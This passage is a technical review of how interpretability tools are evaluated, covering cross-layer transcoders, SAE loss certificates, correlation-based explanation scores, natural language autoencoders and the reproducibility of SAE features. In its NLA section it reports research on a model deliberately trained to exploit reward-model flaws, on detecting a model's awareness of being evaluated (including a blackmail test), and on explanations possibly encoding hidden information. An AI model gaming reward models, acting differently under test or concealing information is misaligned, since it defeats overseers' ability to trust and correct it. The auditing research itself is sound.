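The risk of a different route is greater when researchers replace many parts of the model at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work by the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all of a model's MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

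ŷ(ℓ) = sum over layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

Here a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the latents at layer ℓ′, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ. The replacement model is the original model with ŷ in place of its MLP outputs.

For an 18-layer language model, the most likely next token from the replacement model built with the largest transcoder matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher. The replacement is still far from a complete substitute, because errors in one layer change the inputs to the next, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

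To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token as a fixed quantity, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was, so the match is no evidence that the latents are right.

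The evidence has to come from interventions. Ameisen and colleagues push the original model's activations along a latent's direction and check whether other latents and the output change as the replacement model predicts. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond. Across their prompts, the results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

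The memorising latent in Olah's absolute-value example shows why a matching output isn't enough, since a latent can match the original network at one input but not at nearby ones. A simplified version of that latent adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. At (1, 1, 1) it correctly returns (1, 1, 1). If the first input rises to 1.1, the original network returns (1.1, 1, 1) but the latent returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

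The Jacobian captures this difference. It is the matrix of how fast each output changes with each input, and in the example it has nonzero entries only on the diagonal for the network, but in all nine positions for the latent. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss, estimating it cheaply with random vectors v:

penalty ∝ mean of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

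The memorising latent disappeared, although the latents for the three inputs involved were still slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match might also be undesirable in a real model, because superposition adds small interference terms to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out.

Olah also notes that an ordinary transcoder can stray only so far from the model's computation, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every layer. Two sorting algorithms would similarly have to be alike if their memory had to match after every step. This constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a latent at an early layer can directly supply part of a much later layer's output. The shortcuts in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* work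 this way. Training favors them whenever they use fewer active latents than the model's own sequence of steps would.

### Certifying a model through its SAE

Splicing results are averages over a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn them into a statistical guarantee. They derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text, using measurements made through the SAE:

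R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's average loss. The proxy is the spliced model, restricted to latents that fired on a separate calibration text. ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and spliced models, and η is the probability that new text activates a latent that did not fire on the calibration text. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss.

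The inequality follows from two bounds. The original model's average loss can exceed the spliced model's by at most ε. The spliced model and the proxy are identical unless the text needs a missing latent, and then they differ by at most Δ. To keep Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix each prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which makes Δ about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. They then add margins for sampling error so that the limit holds with 95% probability.

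For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits, which sum to 7.17. With 10,000 test sequences, the margins raise the limit to 7.92. The guarantee assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the same source as the new text, here 32-token pieces of English web text. It also assumes that the model, the SAE and the set of latents were fixed before testing.

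Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative, or "non-vacuous", if the limit is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. By this standard they certified one SAE each for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with about 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 test sequences. (These figures are for a stricter version that allows for every possible set of latents of the same size.) For Llama they also compared layers. The limit in this table is the value without sampling margins:

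| Llama-3-8B layer | Loss after splicing (original 5.29) | Same top prediction | Limit | Certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 | no |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 | no |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 | no |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 | yes |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 10.72 | yes |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 | yes |

The standard is very lenient. The layer 20 SAE passes even though the spliced model agrees with the original's top prediction only about a third of the time. The spliced model also scores 44% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning where guessing gives 25%, compared with 63% for the original. When splicing raises the loss, the formula counts the increase twice, once in the spliced model's loss and once in ε. The limit is therefore roughly the original loss plus 2ε, so an SAE for Llama can pass with ε as high as 5.8 bits if few latents are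 missing. Layer 16 would also have passed if its calibration set had covered all the latents it needed.

The certificate is also an indirect way to bound the original model's loss. Measuring that loss directly on the same 10,000 sequences gives a bound of 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say its purpose is to test whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's behaviour, in a purely predictive sense. For that purpose, ε is more informative than whether the SAE passes, and it has its own sampling margin.

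Their analysis of where the damage arises is more useful. They spliced in a reconstruction and measured how far the model had diverged after each further layer. When they spliced it into Llama's early layers, a moderate initial difference grew quickly within one or two layers, while in late layers the difference started small and barely grew. The same reconstruction error can therefore do different amounts of damage depending on how many layers follow and what they compute. GPT-2 small showed little difference between layers, so the pattern isn't general.

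The poor results for Llama's early layers may partly reflect the test conditions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed 64 active latents per token for every model, but the Llama SAEs were built to use 192. At layer 30, raising the limit from 64 to 128 cut the number of sequences needed for a certificate from about 5,000 to about 1,000.

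## Scoring explanations by correlation with activations

Splicing tests a whole dictionary at once, so a good result can hide many bad latents. To judge latents one by one, researchers use automated interpretability scores. The original score is the Pearson correlation between a latent's real activations and those predicted from a written explanation of it. Even a perfect score would not show that the latent matches a feature of the model, and a poor explanation can also score high.

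### Explain, simulate, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They applied it to neurons, and other researchers later used it for SAE latents. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives excerpts of text on which the neuron fires strongly, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
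2. A second model, the simulator, receives the explanation and some text without the activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the Pearson correlation r between the predicted and the real activations.

Correlation suits this setup because the simulator's scale has no fixed relation to the neuron's own units. It also has a simple meaning. If one stretches and shifts the predictions b to fit the real activations a as well as possible, the share of variance left unexplained is

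min over α, β of Σ(aᵢ − αbᵢ − β)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)² = 1 − r²

so an explanation needs an r of about 0.7 to account for half of the variance.

Bills and colleagues scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI's summary reports that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's.

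These figures depend on the tools of 2023 as much as on GPT-2. A neuron can score badly because it responds to several unrelated things, because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, or because the simulator misapplied a good explanation, and the score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### How a few strong activations decide the score

Suppose a latent fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens, once at strength 10 and nine times at strength 1. One explanation picks out only the strongest token, so the simulator predicts 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The average activation is 0.019 and the average prediction is 0.001. The numerator of r is 10 − 1,000 × 0.019 × 0.001 = 9.98 and the denominator is √(108.6 × 0.999) = 10.42, so r is 0.96.

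A second explanation covers all ten tokens but doesn't indicate that the feature activates more strongly on one of them, so the simulator predicts an activation of 1 on each.

| Explanation | Firings it finds | F1 | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest token | 1 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| All ten tokens, equally strong | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The explanation that misses nine of the ten firings has a much higher correlation than the other one. This is because correlation depends on squared deviations, and the strongest token accounts for 100 of the 109 in the sum of squared activations.

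This weighting is defensible for some purposes. A latent firing at 10 adds ten times as much of its decoder direction to the reconstruction as it does when firing at 1, and some weak activations may be interference. Someone who wants to know where a latent contributes most can therefore reasonably rely on r. But r is a poor guide for claiming that a latent fires only on a certain kind of text, or for deciding whether to flag text whenever the latent fires.

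Correlation ignores scale and offset. If the simulator in the first case had predicted 4 on the strongest token and 3 on the other 999, r would still be 0.96, even though the latent is inactive on 99% of tokens. This does little harm if people only read the explanation, because a phrase rarely implies exact numbers. But the offset matters if someone replaces the model's real activations with the simulated ones, because the later layers would receive it.

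### How the choice of test text changes the score

Most latents fire rarely, so random text is an inefficient test. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 94% chance of not firing on any of 640 random tokens, and the correlation is undefined when all the real activations are zero. Researchers therefore add text that they know activates the latent, which changes the mistakes the test can detect.

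Suppose a latent fires only on the word "Monday", always with the same strength, and the explanation is "days of the week". "Monday" makes up 10 of every 100,000 tokens, and the other six days make up another 60. Over all text, r is 0.38, because the latent doesn't fire on six of every seven tokens that fit the explanation. Suppose the test uses five excerpts that contain "Monday" and no other day, plus five random excerpts, with 64 tokens in each. The mistake can show up only in the 320 random tokens, which contain 0.19 other day names on average. In about 83% of such tests, no other day appears and r is 1.

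Testing only on the strongest excerpts makes the problem worse. Without random text, the test can't show that an explanation is too broad. It also leaves out weak firings, such as the nine in the earlier example, so an explanation of a latent's strongest activations would be tested only on those activations.

### Sanity checks for the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two checks that any score for explanations should pass. Both start with labels that mark where a concept occurs. One check deletes many of the correct labels at random, and the other adds false ones at random. The score should fall clearly in both cases.

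A simple example is a latent that fires with equal strength on 10 of 1,000 tokens and a concept that occurs on exactly those tokens. In this table, balanced accuracy is the average of the labels' accuracy on tokens where the latent fires and their accuracy on tokens where it doesn't fire.

| Score | Correct labels | Five labels deleted | Ten false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
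| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy barely changes, because the latent is silent on 99% of tokens and the labels are still correct for nearly all of those tokens. Precision does not detect the deletions, and recall does not detect the additions. In experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues, Pearson correlation and F1 were among the few scores that passed both checks.

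This is an advantage of correlation over simpler scores, but the problems above remain. The check deletes labels at random, whereas the explanation with an r of 0.96 systematically leaves out the weakest firings. Correlation also detects false labels only when the text is representative. In the "Monday" test, r usually stayed at 1 even though six sevenths of the labels were false.

### Detection and fuzzing

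Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use tests that need less compute and ask a judge model for yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads the explanation and several excerpts and decides which excerpts make the latent fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones the latent fires on. An explanation that gets the topic right but the token wrong can therefore do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

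Both tests count a weak firing the same as a strong one. If the test set includes weak firings, an explanation that covers only the strongest activations will therefore lose points, whereas under Pearson correlation it may not.

Explanations that are too broad can still score well. Consider a detection test for the "Monday" latent with equal numbers of excerpts that contain "Monday" and excerpts drawn at random. Given the explanation "days of the week", the judge classifies every "Monday" excerpt correctly. A random excerpt of 64 tokens has only about a 4% chance of containing another day, so the judge also gets about 96% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 98%. Fuzzing wouldn't help, because the explanation matches the correct token whenever "Monday" appears. A better test would include excerpts about other days, where the latent doesn't activate. Choosing such excerpts requires some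 idea of how the explanation might be wrong.

Automated scores of this kind also vary when researchers repeat the scoring, and SAEs trained on models with random weights can score well too.

### Whether a latent fires on everything it should

When an explanation predicts that a latent will fire and it doesn't, the explanation may be too broad or the latent may be unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) distinguishes these cases by testing the latent without the explanation. Tian, Tian and Hu collect 15 short excerpts on which a latent fires, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind, and run these through the model and the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

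Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE from Google's Gemma Scope with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. The correlation between sensitivity and automated interpretability score was only 0.24. Some of the disagreement came from noise in the interpretability score, since latents with high sensitivity and low scores mostly looked interpretable on inspection. But of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts that should have activated them, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

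To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts, people compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated to the examples.

Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on two models. Feature absorption, which gets worse as SAEs get wider, would produce such a trend. Allowing more latents to be active per token raised sensitivity.

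Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any latent that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or that often stopped firing when they cut an example down to a short excerpt. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in the million-latent SAEs, so the results provide little evidence about rare latents or those that depend on long contexts.

Low sensitivity may mean that the SAE is unfaithful to the model because it fails to detect a feature that the model represents in all of these texts. Alternatively, the model may represent a finer distinction than the human raters noticed, in which case the latent is correctly inactive. In both cases, the short description that people would give the latent is wrong about when it fires.

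### Predicting activations without explaining their effect

An explanation can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without describing what the neuron does. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations, so they would get the same score. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar text, because it only describes a correlation.

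Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They checked whether each neuron fires on all texts that mention the concept in its explanation and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether the model's output changed as the concept would suggest. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

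The weak causal effects don't prove that the explanations are wrong about what the neurons represent. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer, and many of them may carry overlapping information, so changing one neuron may have little effect even if its explanation is correct. The error rates are harder to explain away, because these explanations had scored well on correlation.

### Goodfire's audit of neurons

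In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that neurons were understandable all along. He helped create the 2023 method at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an American AI startup. In passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Cammarata reports "preliminary audits" of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole appears to be one side of a neuron, with positive and negative activations counted separately.

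If this is right, it weakens the case for extracting features from MLPs at all. Neurons are parts of the model by construction, so nobody needs to ask whether the method invented them. (The residual stream has no neurons, so the argument applies less directly to SAEs trained there.)

The audit depends on someone finding a single concept that unites a neuron's activations. Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as a standard case of polysemanticity, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. In a language model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed "pr" words there too. Another neuron responded first to "iy", then during training also to "diy", and finally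 to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and counts it as one function with offshoots.

News reports compare the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI could interpret in 2023. Mowshowitz objects that the two figures are not comparable, and the difference in criteria supports his objection. In 2023, a written explanation had to predict more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations, whereas the new audit only requires a neuron to have one main job. If that job accounted for 40% of the variance and related offshoots accounted for the rest, the neuron could pass the audit, but an explanation of its main job would fall short of the 2023 threshold.

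The best evidence on this point comes from re-examining the old model. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come entirely from better tools and a different standard. Differences between old and new models explain at most the remaining 20 points, and some of those may come from counting poles instead of whole neurons.

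Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture.

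A person who searches long enough can find something in common between almost any two things, which makes Nanda's complaint serious. The V-shape explanation does make predictions that could have failed. The neuron also fires on pool tables and fox faces, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The 90% figure would be more convincing if every explanation had passed a test like this on new data. A useful control would be to mix the activations of two unrelated neurons and count how often an auditor still finds one main function. IBTimes UK describes the audit as preliminary, with a technical companion paper still to come.

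### Scoring an explanation by rebuilding the activation

The scores so far each apply to one neuron or latent across many tokens. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the whole activation at a single token in words. The description's score is how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed this method at Anthropic and presented it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA uses a few paragraphs of text in place of an SAE's list of latent activations.

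An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and outputs a vector. Training aims to reduce the squared distance between that vector and the original activation:

L = mean of ‖h − R(z)‖²

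where h is the activation, z is the explanation that the verbalizer wrote for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output.

Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes explanations for new activations and receives a higher reward the smaller the reconstruction error is. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to map these explanations to the right activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far.

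The NLAs explain 30–40% of the variance after the warm start and 60–80% after the main stage. These figures use the squared-size formula, with all activations rescaled to the same length. Most figures for SAEs are higher, but an NLA has to pass everything through ordinary text.

Unlike Pearson correlation, variance explained counts errors of scale and offset, covers the whole vector, and needs no hand-picked excerpts. But the formula doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text while the variance explained went up.

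The verbalizer could also learn to encode information in its wording that only the reconstructor can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling an explanation's bullet points, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. The variance explained fell only slightly each time, which suggests that most of the usable information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Good reconstruction with invented details

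NLA explanations often contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included a historical source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller Claude model to split explanations into individual claims and check each against the text. For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the text's theme were correct, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about specific details.

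The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the variance explained by the reconstruction rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true. Repetition was a more practical guide, because claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be correct.

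A wrong detail in an explanation may still help the reconstructor. If a text is about a Korean dynasty and the explanation names the wrong king of that dynasty, the name still points to roughly the right part of activation space. Deleting a false but related claim did hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one.

An experiment outside Anthropic shows that explanations containing little truth can still allow good reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, both trained with Anthropic's published code. One had a normal warm start. For the other's warm start, the experimenters told Claude to write false statements about each snippet.

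| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after full training | 70% | 68% |
| Correct claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Correct claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs differ by two percentage points in final variance explained, but one produces about ten times as many correct claims as the other. In the normal NLA, the stage that improved reconstruction also cut the share of correct claims by almost two thirds.

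One reason is that the last paragraph of each description usually covers the final token, which Claude mostly quoted correctly even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained with only this last paragraph explained 67% of the variance, so the paragraphs about the wider text added very little. The false statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

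The experiment used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup for that model. Its normal NLA was also far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the numbers probably overstate the problem for larger models. But the Opus NLA explained less of the variance, at 61%, which is further evidence that reconstruction doesn't measure accuracy.

When Claude added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every explanation in the warm start, the sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 training steps of the main stage. Explanations have limited space, and a sentence that never changes can't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another. Training for reconstruction therefore removes useless text, but it doesn't remove false text that helps the reconstructor distinguish activations.

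### Evidence from audits

Because reconstruction can't establish that an explanation is right, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help people learn about a model. In one case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the foreign language well before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. The researchers then looked for a cause and found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Because the training data is independent evidence, this case is stronger support than any reconstruction score.

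The researchers also changed explanations to see how this affected the model. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, an NLA explanation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

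A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented research documents. AI agents had to find the root cause of its odd behaviour, and agents with an NLA could do so without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test, because their latents captured individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the general idea of reward-model flaws.

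This result is good evidence that NLAs are useful for auditing, but weaker evidence that each explanation describes its activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. It might detect a chocolate recipe in the activation and supply the link to reward models from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out knowledge that the model has. An auditor may not care whether that knowledge came from the activation or the verbalizer, but it matters for claims about what the model was computing at that token.

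The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's use of NLAs to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, both about designing evaluations.

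The measure also responded to experimental changes as expected. It rose when researchers pushed the activations towards a "this is a test" direction and fell when they pushed the other way, and more realistic prompts never raised it. However, it flags a response on the basis of any one of 50 explanations, so an error rate of 0.1% per explanation would flag about 5% of responses by chance. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly mentioned being tested in more responses than the measure flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare sets of conditions, and advise against reading the percentages as the model's degree of belief.

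## Agreement between features from different training runs and models

An automated interpretability score depends on how good the written explanation is. Retraining the SAE provides a check that needs no explanation and no list of true features. SAE training starts from random weights, so researchers can train a second SAE on the same activations with a different random seed. Because the language model is unchanged, latents that match its features should appear in both SAEs, while latents that exist only because of the starting weights should not.

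### Comparing activations and comparing directions

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two training runs requires matching each latent in one SAE to a latent in the other. Researchers can run both SAEs on the same text and match each latent to the one whose activations have the highest Pearson correlation with its own. They can also match it to the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own, which requires no text.

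The two methods can disagree, as a construction by Delisle and Tan shows. In it, all activations lie along (1, 0, 0). The first SAE has latents along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), and the second has latents along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). For the activation (6, 0, 0), all four latents fire at 5, and each SAE's pair adds up to (6, 0, 0) because the 0.8 and −0.8 components cancel. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly, and all four latents fire together at equal strength, so every correlation is 1. Yet the cosine similarity between a latent from the first SAE and one from the second is only 0.36, so steering the model with one would push it in a quite different direction from steering with the other.

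When only one of two training runs shows feature absorption, the parent latents from the two runs can point in the same direction even though one stays off on some tokens where the other fires.

### Matching latents between language models

Cosine similarity can't be used to compare features from different language models. The models may have different numbers of dimensions, and even two models with the same architecture will have unrelated coordinates if trained from different random weights. Researchers therefore compare the features' activations. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different seeds, trained an SAE on each, and used the Pearson correlation between activations to find each latent's closest counterpart in the other model. Features that recur across models are often called universal.

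*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lan and colleagues that the spaces spanned by SAE latents remain similar even across different language models. This is a weaker claim than saying that the individual latents match, because many sets of directions span the same space.

Latents from two models can correlate highly merely because both track the same statistics of the text. Even a model with random weights gives each token its own vector. SAEs trained on two such models could each have a latent that fires on "the", with a correlation near 1, although neither model has learned anything about that word. A match is therefore good evidence that a latent is not an accident of one training run, but weak evidence that either model uses it. A stricter test would be to intervene on both latents and compare the effects on the models'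 outputs.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

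Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The cosine similarities formed two clusters, one for close matches and one for latents whose assigned partner was largely unrelated.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of latents were missing from all eight other runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so latents differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

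Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 on detection, but its cosine similarity with the latent it was paired with in the other run was 0.10. It may be a real feature that the other SAE had too few latents to include. If a model has 100 equally useful features and each SAE learns 30 of them at random, two SAEs will share nine on average, or 30% of their latents, even though every latent matches a real feature.

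Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the SAEs larger, so a shortage of latents probably doesn't fully explain the incomplete overlap. In the example with 100 features, more latents would have raised it. However, larger SAEs may also pick up rarer features, which are harder to learn consistently, and longer training did increase overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not provide a universal list of the model's features.

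### The pairwise MCC

Song and colleagues are more optimistic and want researchers to report agreement between runs as a standard measure. They propose the pairwise MCC, which compares the dictionaries of two training runs using the same MCC as the tests with known features. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, the pairwise MCC was about 0.80. Two random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.15.

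Agreement was much lower for rare latents than for common ones. The few latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Cosine also tracked similarity in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines.

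A pairwise MCC of 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that recur. It could mean that every latent has a partner at 0.8, or that 60% have an identical partner and 40% have one at 0.5. Song and colleagues didn't require the encoders to agree, and they picked the training settings that gave each design its highest pairwise MCC. Their figure is therefore closer to the best achievable agreement than to that of a typical SAE, and it doesn't contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a different part of the same model.

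Song and colleagues used artificial data, whose true features are known, to compare agreement between runs with recovery of the true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the SAEs had an MCC of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with one another, because different runs used the surplus latents differently. With 800 true features and 80 latents, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Agreement between runs was lower than recovery in both cases, and they treat it as a practical lower bound on recovery. This bound holds for their data, but it fails if the runs make the same error.

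### Reconstruction converges before the directions do

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that another run would find the same latents, because the error levels off much earlier in training than the agreement between runs does. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when the decoder directions of different runs were no more similar than those of random dictionaries. Their cosine similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random level of about 0.30. The random level is this high because the transformer has only 128 dimensions, and a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance in a larger model.

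*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) reports the same pattern for training with limited compute on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Longer training brought the directions closer together, but agreement between the latents' activations lagged behind. Directions may therefore match closely even when the latents don't yet fire on the same tokens. The paper recommends reporting every stability score next to the score of a random dictionary and also testing activations on held-out text.

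Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was already fairly close to the large SAE's at 5 million, and very close at 25 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, agreement between the latents was far from complete:

| Training activations | Same partner in encoder and decoder matching | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
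|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Having the same partner in both matchings is a weak form of agreement. In one such pair from ReLU SAEs, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. The starting weights may also have affected the middle column. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights. If the SAEs started from the same weights, two latents with the same index that barely changed during training would match without either having learned anything.

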